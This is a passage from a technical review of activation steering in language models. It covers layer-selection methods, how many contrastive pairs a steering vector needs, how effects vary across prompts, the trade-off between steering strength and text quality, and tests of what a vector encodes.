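The separation index d′ compares the distance between the two averages with the spread of the texts around them. Braun had introduced it to predict which datasets would yield effective vectors, and Hundia and colleagues used it to choose layers. For an activation h, a steering vector v and the midpoint m between the two averages, they compute

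κ = 2(h − m)·v / ‖v‖²

This is the position of h along the steering direction, on a scale where the negative average lies at −1 and the positive average at +1. The index is then

d′ = |mean(κ₊) − mean(κ₋)| / √(½(var(κ₊) + var(κ₋)))

where κ₊ and κ₋ are the positions of the positive and negative texts. The numerator is always 2 on the texts that produced the vector, so the spread decides the result. If the positions on each side have a standard deviation of 0.65, d′ is 2/0.65, or about 3.1, and the two sets hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap a great deal. Multiplying every activation by ten changes neither κ nor d′, so larger activations in later layers don't distort the comparison.

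Hundia and colleagues ranked layers by d′ for five behaviors, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three models of 8–9 billion parameters. They then steered either at the top-ranked layer alone (5 runs) or at each of the top three layers in turn (15 runs), and kept the run that did best on validation questions. The table shows the median share of the full 110-run sweep's gain that each option achieved.

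| Where they read the activations | Top-ranked layer | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter in multiple-choice questions | 83% | 97% |
| All tokens of an open-ended answer, averaged | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of an open-ended answer | 33% | 90% |

The second row matters most for prose, where averaging over tokens is usual. The medians don't reflect some failures. With averaged tokens, a vector for survival instinct in Llama 3.1 8B raised the score from 0.23 to 0.50 at the best of the top three layers, and to 0.76 at the best layer in the sweep.

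The test covered only layers 10 to 31, so it doesn't show whether d′ would avoid very early layers. The researchers also compared their choices only with the full sweep. If many layers work about equally well, a random choice could also recover much of the gain.

Nor does a high d′ show that the vector encodes the intended property, since a confound can separate the two sets just as well.

### Topological selection

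Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, start from the differences within pairs rather than from the two sets. Their method, TopoSteer, first rescales every dimension of the activations to the same spread. It then treats each pair's difference as a point and finds the shortest tree of straight lines that connects all the points. The layer's score is the total length of the tree:

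s = Σ w(e), summed over the lines e of the shortest tree

where w(e) is the length of a line. Suppose that the differences lie on a single axis at 3, 4 and 6. The tree connects 3 to 4 and 4 to 6, so its length is 1 + 2 = 3. Adding 10 to every difference would make the steering vector much longer but leave the score at 3. What raises the score is variation between pairs, and the method picks the layers where it is highest.

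This can reverse the ranking that a separation measure gives. Let B be the squared distance between the averages along the steering direction, suitably scaled, and W the spread within each set. Nguyen and colleagues use the separation score

D = B / (B + W)

If the two sets are equally large and both measures use the same activations, D equals d′²/(d′² + 4), so D and d′ rank layers identically. If the averages stay fixed and every text's distance from its set's average doubles, the tree becomes twice as long, W becomes four times as large, and D falls. For example, if B is 4 and W starts at 1, D drops from 0.8 to 0.5. The researchers prove that tree length and D move in opposite directions under any such change in spread, though real layers differ in other ways too.

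It isn't obvious why more variation between pairs should make an average of their differences more useful, so the case for TopoSteer rests on its results. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on six personality datasets with yes-or-no answers, in five models. They compared it with the separation score alone, a random choice, and LayerNavigator, an earlier method that adds to D a measure of how closely the differences agree in direction. Averaged over the five models, steering at one layer gave the target answer these probabilities:

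| How they chose the layer | Probability of the target answer |
|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% |
| Separation score | 76.5% |
| At random | 76.6% |
| LayerNavigator | 77.7% |
| TopoSteer | 78.0% |
| TopoSteer with all differences scaled to length one | 79.2% |

The length-one version's lead comes from one model, Qwen2.5 3B, where it scored 71.8% and LayerNavigator scored 64.3%. Without that model, LayerNavigator and both versions of TopoSteer are within 0.3 points of one another. In 15 comparisons that used one, two or three layers at once, the length-one version beat LayerNavigator ten times, tied once and lost four times. The main version won seven times, tied once and lost seven times. These results are hard to reconcile with the theory that the size of the differences carries the useful information, because the better version discards the size.

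More surprisingly, the separation score did no better than chance, although d′ had worked well for Hundia and colleagues. Hundia and colleagues tried five steering multipliers, up to 10, at each layer and kept the best. Nguyen and colleagues used a multiplier of 1 everywhere, so a layer where only stronger steering works would have looked like a poor choice. Their gains were also only a few points, which makes it hard to tell good selectors from bad ones. In Hundia and colleagues' test, steering often raised accuracy by 30 points or more.

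When the researcher has time to measure the effects of steering, those measurements are still a better guide than geometry. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, train a selector on the effects of steering at single layers. When Nguyen and colleagues ran a version of this approach on their own datasets, it averaged 81.3% over one to three layers and took 15.9 minutes, while TopoSteer averaged 78.9% and took 8.4 minutes. Part of the advantage may come from choosing layers separately for each input.

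A sensible compromise is to rank the layers by d′, then try several steering strengths at each of the three highest-ranked layers and at one or two layers in the middle of the model.

### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation to see which word it favors. The main measure is the share of prompts for which that word is the correct answer:

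A(l) = (number of prompts whose top word at layer l is correct) / (number of prompts)

For "Paris is the capital of", the correct word is "France". The calculation needs no training and adds about 10% to the compute needed to run the prompts through the model.

The Linear Accessibility Profile combines A(l) with two further measures. One is how strongly a small random change at the layer affects the output. The other is the accuracy of a small neural network that Billa trained to correct the activation before the output layer reads it. Comparing that accuracy with A(l) gives three regimes:

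| Logit lens | Trained network | Predicted result of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | No method works, because the answer isn't there yet |
| Fails | Succeeds | The difference of means fails, but a nonlinear method might work |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The difference of means works |

The middle regime is the least certain. A trained network may compute an answer that the model hasn't computed yet, so the network's success doesn't prove that the model already represents the answer. Billa suggests that sparse-autoencoder features could steer in this regime, but didn't test this.

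Billa tested whether the profile predicts which concepts can be steered. He made 25 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, and tested steering on 23 or 24 of them, depending on the model. The rank correlation between a concept's peak A(l) and the largest effect of steering was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Many concepts scored near zero on both, which inflates these figures. Among concepts with a peak A(l) above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three.

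Correlations between A(l) and the steering effect ranged from 0.63 to 0.92, but both quantities tend to rise with depth. When Billa controlled for depth in Gemma 2 2B, the correlation over five groups of prompts fell from 0.78 to 0.51, and the correlation for geography was no longer statistically significant.

In the same model, steering at the layer with the highest A(l) achieved at least 99.6% of the best possible effect in all five groups when the last layer was excluded. When it was included, the last layer had the highest A(l) for geography, but steering there had almost no effect. The much simpler rule of always steering at the second-to-last layer achieved at least 99.6% of the best possible effect in three groups, 92% for arithmetic and 79% for geography.

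Billa explains the correlations by proposing that the output layer treats an added vector roughly as it treats an activation. If the output layer gives "Paris" a high score when applied to the vector alone, adding the vector makes "Paris" more likely. By contrast, steering had almost no effect for the distinction between even and odd numbers. The logit lens gave the right answer for 27% of the prompts, but the output layer ranked "odd" below more than 13,000 other tokens when applied to the steering vector.

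The method needs a single correct word for every prompt. Sycophancy and eerie prose have no such word, so using the profile to choose a layer for most properties of style requires a different measure.

### Where probes read best and where steering works best

Many researchers steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. But probe accuracy was a poor guide to the best layer for steering in all three models that Wang and colleagues tested.

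| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.00 | 0.74 | 7 layers |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.81 | 0.48 | 10 layers |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 9 layers |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding the joy vector at the layer where the probe performed best raised the classifier's score by 0.02, no more than a random vector did. Adding joy vectors at four layers between 10 and 22 raised it by 0.55. The paper reports this as a 26-fold gap, but the comparison is between steering at four layers and steering at one. At layer 18 alone, the increase was 0.15, about seven times the effect at the probe's layer, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

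The models handle images and sound as well as text. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the researchers trained the probes on activations from sound and images and tested them on text, so the best layer for these probes may not be the best for an ordinary text probe. The result for MiniCPM-o is also doubtful, because adding joy vectors at four layers had no detectable effect, and the peak of such a weak response could be mostly noise. Probe accuracy and steering effect were still related, with correlations across layers between 0.36 and 0.55.

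A text-only model shows a similar gap. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, looked for the best layers for three properties in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers:

| Property | Best layer for detection | Best five layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

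Detection of deception was nearly perfect from layer 11 to layer 20, so the exact layer where it peaked means little. For the other two, steering worked best nine or ten layers earlier than detection did.

The researchers chose layers by how steering at them affected the model's judgment of a transcript, such as whether the assistant in it was being deceptive. The best layers for steering what the model writes could be different, because on new kinds of prompts, vectors for deception and high stakes changed the model's judgments but hardly changed its own answers.

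Billa's results suggest why probe accuracy is uninformative. A trained classifier could tell the two groups of prompts apart with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. With thousands of dimensions, it can nearly always find a direction that separates them. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the classifier's best layer raised the probability of the target word by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. For arithmetic, the classifier's best layer happened to work well for steering too, raising the probability by 0.113, compared with 0.130 at the best steering layer.

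This is consistent with the success of d′, even though d′ also measures how well two sets separate. d′ measures separation along the steering vector itself, while a probe can use any direction, including one that has no effect on later layers. Probe accuracy also stops at 100%, so many layers are nearly tied. d′ has no upper limit, so it can still rank layers where both sets are perfectly separable.

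### Middle or late layers

Steering a model's behavior usually works best at layers near the middle, but Billa found that steering changed single-word facts only at late layers. In Gemma 2 2B, a vector made from prompts with the answers "London" and "Paris" had no effect at layer 13 of 26. At layer 22, it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

| Target | What the researchers measured | Layers that worked best |
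|---|---|---|
| Emotion, Wang and colleagues | A classifier's score for the generated text | 15–20 in models with 28–36 layers |
| Deception, high stakes and sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio | The model's judgment of a transcript | 6–15 of 32 |
| Refusal, Billa | The probability of complying | 8–15 of 16 |
| Single-word facts, Billa | The probability of one word | 22–24 of 26 |

The two targets need different processing in the later layers. A fact vector has to raise the probability of one word. It can do this directly late in the model, where the activation is close to the form the output layer uses. If the vector is added in the middle, the prompt may counteract it, because later layers can still use "Big Ben" to retrieve London. A neutral prompt contains little that contradicts joy, but a joy vector has to affect many different words over many sentences. This is easier if several layers remain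 to adapt the vector to the context.

The choice of measure also contributes to the difference. A test that looks only at the next word favors vectors that directly change that word's probability, and a vector added very late may do little more than switch between output labels. A classifier that scores 80 tokens of generated text favors vectors whose effect lasts and fits the context.

Billa could steer facts only where the logit lens already showed the answer. Emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni had to be steered earlier. The name of the target emotion typically entered the lens's top 50 words at layer 23, but steering worked best a few layers before that and had almost no effect from layer 25 on.

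Billa's refusal experiment supports the explanation based on the target, because it shows a behavior, refusal, responding to steering at the middle layer in the same paper. The comparison is imperfect because the refusal experiment used a different model, Llama 3.2 1B, and Billa chose its layer by how well harmful and harmless prompts separated, which is closer to d′ than to the logit lens.

The behavior results are the better guide for a style or a way of telling a story. It makes sense to sweep mostly the layers between about one third and three quarters of the model's depth, plus a few outside that range as a check.

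### Steering several layers at once

A vector can have a clear effect at the layer where it is added without changing the model's output. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B as it rated the emotions and genres of short stories. They used the weights of a linear probe as the vector for happiness and added it at a single layer. Probes at later layers showed that the shift disappeared within a few layers, and the model's ratings didn't change. When they added probe vectors across a span of about seven layers, the shift lasted to the output.

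Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to later layers that correct the change. But the difference of means worked at a single layer in the same model, so the problem also depends on the vector. Probe weights can point in directions that have little influence on later computation. The two kinds of vector may also have differed in strength, because the researchers scaled the probe weights to length one and don't describe scaling the difference of means.

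Adding vectors at several layers increases the total shift in the residual stream. If K neighboring layers have nearly the same unit vector, and the researcher adds each with strength α, the total shift after the last of them is about Kα. A fair comparison with steering at a single layer with strength α would use α/K at each of the K layers.

Wang and colleagues kept the strength per layer the same when they steered at several layers. Their four-layer result for joy, 0.55 against 0.15 at layer 18, could therefore come from greater total strength, a better distribution of it across layers, or both. In 8 of the 12 pairs of layers they tried, two joy vectors together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, most strongly in the middle of the model. For sadness, half of the pairs did worse than the best single layer.

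Bajwa and Poesio steer a block of five neighboring layers because they found the effect spread across neighbors. Each layer gets its own vector, scaled so that a strength of 1 moves the average text without the property to the average text with it. Making a shift that large at all five layers may well be too much. With the difference of means for sycophancy, the coherence of answers on new math questions fell from 9.2 out of 10 at a strength of 0.5 to 4.2 at a strength of 1.

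Steering at more layers doesn't reliably help, even when the text stays fluent. With layers chosen by LayerNavigator, steering at three instead of one raised the probability of the target answer from 81.3% to 86.4% in Llama 3 8B, but lowered it from 83.4% to 81.8% in Qwen2.5 32B. Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding the layers one by one and recomputing the remaining vectors from the already steered model. This accounts for how the first change affects later activations, but it didn't consistently improve results.

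Trying all combinations of layers quickly becomes impractical. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 sets of three. Nelwan and Wicaksono tested every set up to that size to find the best possible result. Their alternative method needs less compute because it picks the layers with the largest individual effects, but it ignores how the layers interact. Two neighboring layers may each work well alone but steer the model too strongly in the same direction when used together.

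Steering at a single layer is the simpler starting point, and it leaves only one vector to interpret. If the effect fades in later layers, steering at three to seven adjacent layers is worth testing, with the strength at each layer reduced to keep the total strength about the same.

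## How many pairs are needed and how evenly the vector works

Even at a well-chosen layer, a steering vector made from too few pairs may consist mostly of noise. The number of pairs needed to average out the noise depends on how similar the differences are from one pair to the next. This similarity also helps predict whether the vector will work on most prompts or only some.

### The effect of sample size

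Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i, and assume that every difference has length one, so that the cosine similarity of two differences is their dot product. Let ρ be the average cosine similarity over all combinations of two different pairs.

The steering vector vₙ is the average of n differences, and its squared length is the average of all n² products dᵢ·dⱼ. In n of these products, a difference meets itself and the result is 1. The other n(n − 1) products average ρ, so

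‖vₙ‖² = (n + n(n − 1)ρ) / n² = (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

As n grows, this approaches ρ. An unlimited supply of similar pairs would therefore give a long-run vector v∞ of length √ρ. The dot product of vₙ and v∞ is about ρ, because nearly all the products in it come from different pairs. Dividing by both lengths gives the cosine similarity:

cos(vₙ, v∞) ≈ ρ / (‖vₙ‖ × √ρ) = √( nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

With ρ = 0.65 and 12 pairs, the fraction is 7.8/8.15 and its square root is about 0.98, so more pairs would hardly change the vector. With ρ = 0.01 and 100 pairs, the fraction is 1/1.99 and its square root is about 0.71, so the vector is still 45 degrees from its long-run direction.

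| Average agreement ρ | Cosine with 12 pairs | Cosine with 100 pairs | Pairs needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.98 | above 0.99 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 176 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 917 |

Adding pairs has diminishing returns because the squared error of an average over n pairs shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so halving the typical error takes four times as many pairs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the 1/n rate for a difference of means in which the positive examples stay fixed and the negative ones are a random sample.

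The formula assumes that the differences have similar lengths and that the pairs are independent. Braun found that the lengths clustered fairly tightly around their average in all 36 of his datasets. The independence assumption is easier to violate. For example, twelve pairs that retell the same two scenes contain less information than twelve pairs about different scenes.

A researcher can estimate ρ by averaging the cosine similarities between every two differences, which means 66 similarities for twelve pairs. Comparing each difference with the steering vector instead would exaggerate the agreement, because that vector is the average of the differences. Even twelve unrelated differences would have a cosine similarity of about 0.29 with their average.

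One can also split the pairs at random into two halves and compute a vector from each. If each half has n pairs, the expected cosine similarity between the two vectors is nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For example, if the vectors from two halves of 50 pairs have a similarity of 0.8, the vector from all 100 pairs should have a similarity of about 0.94 with the long-run vector.

### A stable vector can be wrong

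The formula describes how close a vector is to the direction it would converge to with more pairs, which need not be the direction of the target property. A confound that recurs in every pair makes the differences more similar, so the vector converges with fewer pairs.

Suppose the target contributes a component of length 1 to every difference, and the noise has length 3 and points in a new direction each time. Then ρ is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and a vector from 12 pairs has a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with the target. If every difference also contains the same confound, of length 3 and at right angles to the target, ρ rises to (1 + 9)/(1 + 9 + 9) = 0.53. A vector from 12 pairs then has a similarity of 0.96 with the direction it would converge to with more pairs, but only about 0.3 with the target. The confound therefore makes the vector look better on any test of stability while moving it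 away from the target.

In Braun's comparison of prompt types, vectors that converged with fewer pairs were not clearly better at steering. Some prompts used an instruction or a set of worked examples to tell the model to show or avoid a behavior, and ended before the answer. Vectors from only 10 pairs of these prompts usually had a similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all the pairs. Vectors recorded at the answer letter, without any instruction, needed far more pairs. If many pairs contain the same instruction, its wording contributes the same difference each time, which would explain the fast convergence. However, the test questions had the same format as the answer-letter pairs, which may have favored the vectors made from those pairs.

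### Convergence in practice

To find out how many pairs he needed, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs for each of the 36 multiple-choice datasets. He then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times for each size, and compared their vectors with the reference. For most datasets, the average similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

These figures are slightly inflated because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Even if the differences were pure noise, a subset of 100 would have a similarity of about 0.45 with the whole. But another of Braun's measurements supports the figures. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the datasets where steering worked best, and more than four times as long in those where it worked worst. According to the formula, this ratio is about 1/√ρ, so ρ was about 0.25 in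 the best datasets and below 0.06 in the worst. Reaching a similarity of 0.95 would then take about 28 pairs in the best datasets and at least 139 in the worst.

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, looked at the effects of the vectors instead of their directions. They steered two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, towards ten targets, including honesty and power seeking. The effect on held-out questions changed little beyond about 80 to 100 examples, and vectors from 160 examples did almost as well as vectors from 800.

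Much smaller samples were enough to avoid most of the damage to the model's other abilities. Hao and colleagues measured this damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. The table shows the change in MMLU score at a steering strength of 2.

| Examples used for the vector | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 2 | −8.9% | −31.6% |
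| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
| 5 | +3.2% | −9.0% |
| 21 | +2.1% | −13.8% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

A vector made from a single pair carries that pair's peculiarities, and adding them to every token evidently does a lot of harm. With five or more examples, the scores have no clear trend. The number of pairs a researcher needs therefore depends on whether they want to limit damage, get the full effect or interpret the vector's direction, which takes the most pairs.

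More pairs of the same kind don't make a vector work on other kinds of prompts. When Hao and colleagues tried their vectors on 540 questions like those real users ask, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

Bas and Novak (2025) studied free text in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, making vectors for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, from writing in capitals to speaking like Marie Curie. Vectors from few examples worked best at low multipliers, while those from more examples kept improving at higher ones. For the vegan persona, the case they plot, they consider 10 examples enough to find the direction but recommend 100 or more for strong steering.

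Bas and Novak were surprised that steering improved even though the measured difference between the two sides shrank as they added examples. The formula for ‖vₙ‖² predicts the shrinking, because noise makes an average vector longer and adding examples reduces the noise. At ρ = 0.1, a vector from 100 pairs is about three quarters as long as one from 10 pairs, so a multiplier of 4 on the cleaner vector moves the activation about as far as a multiplier of 3 on the noisier one. Bas and Novak don't describe scaling the vectors to a common length, so the shorter length may be part of why vectors from more examples tolerate higher multipliers.

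### Effects that vary from prompt to prompt

Early work on steering mostly reported average effects. Tan and colleagues were the first to analyze systematically how the effect varies from one input to the next. For each multiple-choice question, they measured

m = logit(positive answer) − logit(negative answer)

where a logit is the score that the model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities. They steered with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the resulting values of m. The slope of the line is the steerability. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the target answer less likely.

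The slopes varied widely in every dataset. They formed a single broad cluster where steering worked well, as for corrigibility, but often formed two clusters where it worked poorly. In some datasets, one of the two clusters lay below zero. An average can hide this pattern. If a vector raises m by 2 on 60 questions and lowers it by 1 on the other 40, the average effect is still +0.8.

The answer letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. This may be because a dataset combines several behaviors that the model represents separately. A vector for "eerie" could have this problem if some pairs contrast menace with safety and others contrast the inexplicable with the ordinary.

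Datasets that were hard to steer in Llama 2 7B Chat tended to be hard in Qwen1.5 14B Chat as well, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so changing the model is unlikely to fix a vector that fails. Because both models received the same pairs, the difficulty could come from either the concepts or the pairs. Braun and colleagues compared seven prompt types and found that the vectors often pointed in different directions but tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Rewording the prompts therefore doesn't seem to help much. However, all seven types used the same underlying questions, so flaws in those questions, rather than the concepts, could still be responsible.

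Two vectors for the same behavior could work equally well on average but fail on different questions, so a question that one vector doesn't work on may still be steerable with another.

Braun and colleagues measured the effect on each question as the change in m at a multiplier of 1. For about a third of all test questions, m moved in the wrong direction. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and a vector with no consistent effect would produce 50%.

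Instructions in the prompt can also weaken a vector. Tan and colleagues made vectors from plain questions and applied them to prompts that told the model to show or avoid the behavior. The vectors usually still worked, though somewhat less well on average. They tended to transfer better when the model's unsteered answers were similar with and without the instruction. This correlation was weak, but it could be a problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

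### Agreement and separation as predictors

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector will work. The first is how closely the pair differences agree, measured as the average cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector. The second is d′, the separation index introduced earlier for choosing layers, which is the distance between the two averages along the vector divided by the spread around them. Across the 36 datasets, vectors with higher values on either measure tended to have larger average effects and fewer reversals.

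Both have a plausible explanation. When the pair differences point in many directions, their average describes few of them well. When the two sets of activations overlap along the vector, an activation's position along it is weak evidence of whether the model represents the behavior as present.

Relative to their average, the lengths of the pair difference vectors varied about as much in datasets that steered well as in those that didn't, so variation in length doesn't seem to explain poor steering. It therefore makes more sense to look for inconsistent directions than to set a separate steering strength for each prompt.

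Matched pairs can show high agreement but low separation. If three texts score 1, 5 and 9 on a formality scale and their formal rewrites score 3, 7 and 11, every rewrite makes the same change, so agreement is perfect. But the two sets overlap heavily, and d′ is only about 0.6. Passages from different books could easily produce this pattern. For matched rewrites, agreement is probably the more informative measure, because subtraction removes what the two texts in each pair share.

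Bas and Novak reached the seemingly contrary conclusion that measures of separation do not predict steering success. Over their 50 behaviors, the correlation between separation and the trait scores of the steered text was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero.

However, their measure differs from d′ because they don't divide by the spread, so it can be large when d′ is small. They describe it in one place as the average difference between positive and negative activations, and in another as the difference in trait scores between the two sets of texts. They also measured success by the trait score of the steered text rather than its change from the unsteered text, so a useless vector can score well if the model already shows the behavior.

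The two findings are therefore compatible. The raw difference between the sets predicts steering success poorly, while agreement and d′ have predicted it in multiple-choice tests on one model. It is not yet known whether they also predict it in free text. Braun cautions that his results are correlations. A concept with a clear linear direction would produce high agreement, good separation and effective steering, so raising the agreement artificially, for example by making all the pairs alike, might not improve the vector.

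How well steering works also depends on the kind of behavior. In Bas and Novak's tests, steering towards personality traits scored 90.8 out of 100, slightly higher than prompting the same model with an instruction, which scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a general disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person.

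### Steering strength and text quality

At low strengths, increasing α usually increases the effect. At high strengths, the activation is so far from any the model produces on its own that the later layers no longer process it properly. In Hao and colleagues' tests, the share of answers showing the target behavior rose up to a strength of 2 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 6 in the 70-billion-parameter model, then fell. Above 10, the models wrote gibberish. Bas and Novak found the same rise and fall in free text for most behaviors, but coherence and relevance declined from the start.

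In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) made vectors for six emotions from labeled Reddit comments. For each vector, they subtracted the average activation for the other categories from the average for the target emotion. They then used the vectors to steer a version of Llama 3 8B at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35 as it answered 19 prompts, such as "Write a letter to your parents". The 190 participants rated the emotions in each text and its comprehensibility from 0 to 7.

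| Strength | Disgust: perceived intensity | Disgust: comprehensibility | Fear: perceived intensity | Fear: comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

The texts remained nearly as comprehensible as without steering up to a strength of about 0.15, and Diallo and colleagues recommend moderate strengths around this value. But at 0.15, disgust had gained only about 30% of the intensity it gained by 0.35. For fear, 0.25 looks like a better compromise, with about 80% of the gain and a loss of 0.57 points in comprehensibility. For disgust, raising the strength from 0.25 to 0.35 added little intensity and lowered comprehensibility by almost two points.

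The effect of a multiplier of 0.15 depends on the setup. Diallo and colleagues added a vector at every layer of the model, so the same multiplier at a single layer would have a much smaller effect.

Steering failed for surprise, whose average rating fell from 1.47 at the lowest strength to 1.18 at the highest. A shortage of examples can't explain this, because the surprise vector came from 5,839 comments and the successful fear vector from only 814. Individual participants often disagreed about the emotions in a text, but averages over ten people were fairly reliable for every emotion except surprise. A test with only one or two readers could therefore be misleading.

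Diallo and colleagues define style as how a text is written rather than its content, but in their examples the content changes too. When asked to describe a typical family's day in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about spaghetti, board games and sitcoms. With the anger vector at a strength of 0.2, the model wrote that the children had to wear the same clothes every day and the mother couldn't afford a washing machine. The narrator hardly sounds angry, but the text describes conditions that might make a reader angry. The vectors came from unpaired comments, which may have differed in subject as well as tone.

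In a summary, such changes are factual errors. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while the models summarized chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They built each vector from 100 pairs and applied it at strengths from −5 to 5. Steering reliably changed the summaries' sentiment, readability and focus on a topic.

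Above a strength of 2, quality fell substantially in all the models. At first, the summaries included invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that weren't in the article. At still higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the target. Sentiment vectors led to more invented facts than readability vectors did, perhaps because a model can simplify a sentence without changing the facts but can't easily make bad news cheerful.

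Toxicity, which the models' safety training suppresses, was much harder to induce. In Llama 3 8B, steering had no visible effect on toxicity below a strength of α = 2, but the summaries began to deteriorate above α = 1. Following the usual advice to increase α until the property appears would have produced mostly repetitive text.

Prompting barely damaged the summaries, but it had a weaker effect than steering in the smaller models. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, asking for an optimistic summary raised the average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. Combining the two often gave the best balance between changing the sentiment and preserving the quality of the summaries. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the combination shifted sentiment by about 0.5 at a strength of 0.5, whereas steering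 alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift.

The researchers also tried skipping the vector at any token whose activation was already beyond the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the effect.

Larger models still wrote coherent summaries at steering strengths that made smaller models' summaries incoherent, and Hao and colleagues saw the same in free text. On MMLU, however, the larger model lost more accuracy at the same strength. A strength that is safe for one model or task therefore needs to be tested again on another.

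It's sensible to test a new vector on prompts that weren't used to make it, at five or more strengths, including zero and at least one negative value. The property, the fluency of the text and its faithfulness to the prompt need separate scores, because a gain in one can hide a loss in another if they are combined into one. The results should also include the share of prompts for which the property moved in the wrong direction.

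### Signs of a bad vector

Many failures leave a recognizable pattern in these tests. The causes below are the most likely ones, though several can occur together.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors from two random halves of the pairs point in different directions | Too few pairs, or a property with no common direction | Add pairs, and define the property more narrowly if the halves still disagree |
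| The halves agree, but steering has little effect at any strength | An unsuitable layer, or a difference that later layers ignore | Test other layers and another way of reading the activations |
| The text changes in a way nobody intended, such as becoming longer | A confound in the pairs | Rewrite or balance the pairs |
| The average effect is good, but many prompts move the wrong way | Several behaviors in one dataset, or an effect of the answer format | Sort the failures by type and make separate vectors |
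| Adding and subtracting the vector both weaken the property | General disruption of the model | Lower the strength |
| The text breaks down before the property appears | A noisy vector, or a behavior that training suppresses | Add pairs, or combine weaker steering with an instruction |
| The property appears along with invented facts | Too much strength, or pairs that differ in content | Lower the strength, then check whether both texts in each pair describe the same events |
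| The vector works only on prompts that resemble the pairs | A vector tied to their format or subject | Use pairs with more varied formats and subjects |

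## Ways to find out what a vector encodes

A vector that reliably makes text eerie may do so by changing the vocabulary, by adding details such as cellars and footsteps, or by leaving it unclear what happened. These explanations predict different results in new situations, so a researcher can test them against one another.

### Three hypotheses and their predictions

If the vector encodes a surface style, steering with it changes the wording, for example towards rarer words and longer sentences, but not the events described. A vector recomputed from pairs in which both texts have the same register should then have little effect.

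A vector that encodes a genre adds the typical subjects and conventions of a kind of text, while one that encodes a mode of representation changes how the text presents events, for example as doubtful or self-contradictory, whatever the topic. In *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement*, Vechtomova, French and colleagues (2026) aim for the second kind with vectors for "modes of perceptual estrangement".

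Suppose we ask a model steered with the eerie vector how to bake bread. A surface-style vector might give "Permit the dough to slumber until it has swollen to twice its bulk", which is still a usable instruction. A genre vector might set the recipe in an abandoned house where something knocks under the floor. A vector for a mode of representation might give "The dough has doubled. It is the same size as before." The words are plain and the subject isn't frightening, but the reader can't tell whether the dough has grown.

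| Test | Surface style | Genre | Mode of representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the vector from pairs with matched register | Effect disappears | Effect remains | Effect remains |
| Recompute it from pairs with the same stock subjects on both sides | Effect remains | Effect weakens or disappears | Effect remains |
| Steer on a remote topic | Unusual words, same facts | Stock subjects appear | Same topic, events in doubt |
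| Steer in another language | Effect weakens, unless the languages share the register | Stock subjects appear in that language | Events in doubt |
| Steer an image generator | Little effect on what the picture shows | Stock objects and settings | Ambiguous or impossible scenes |

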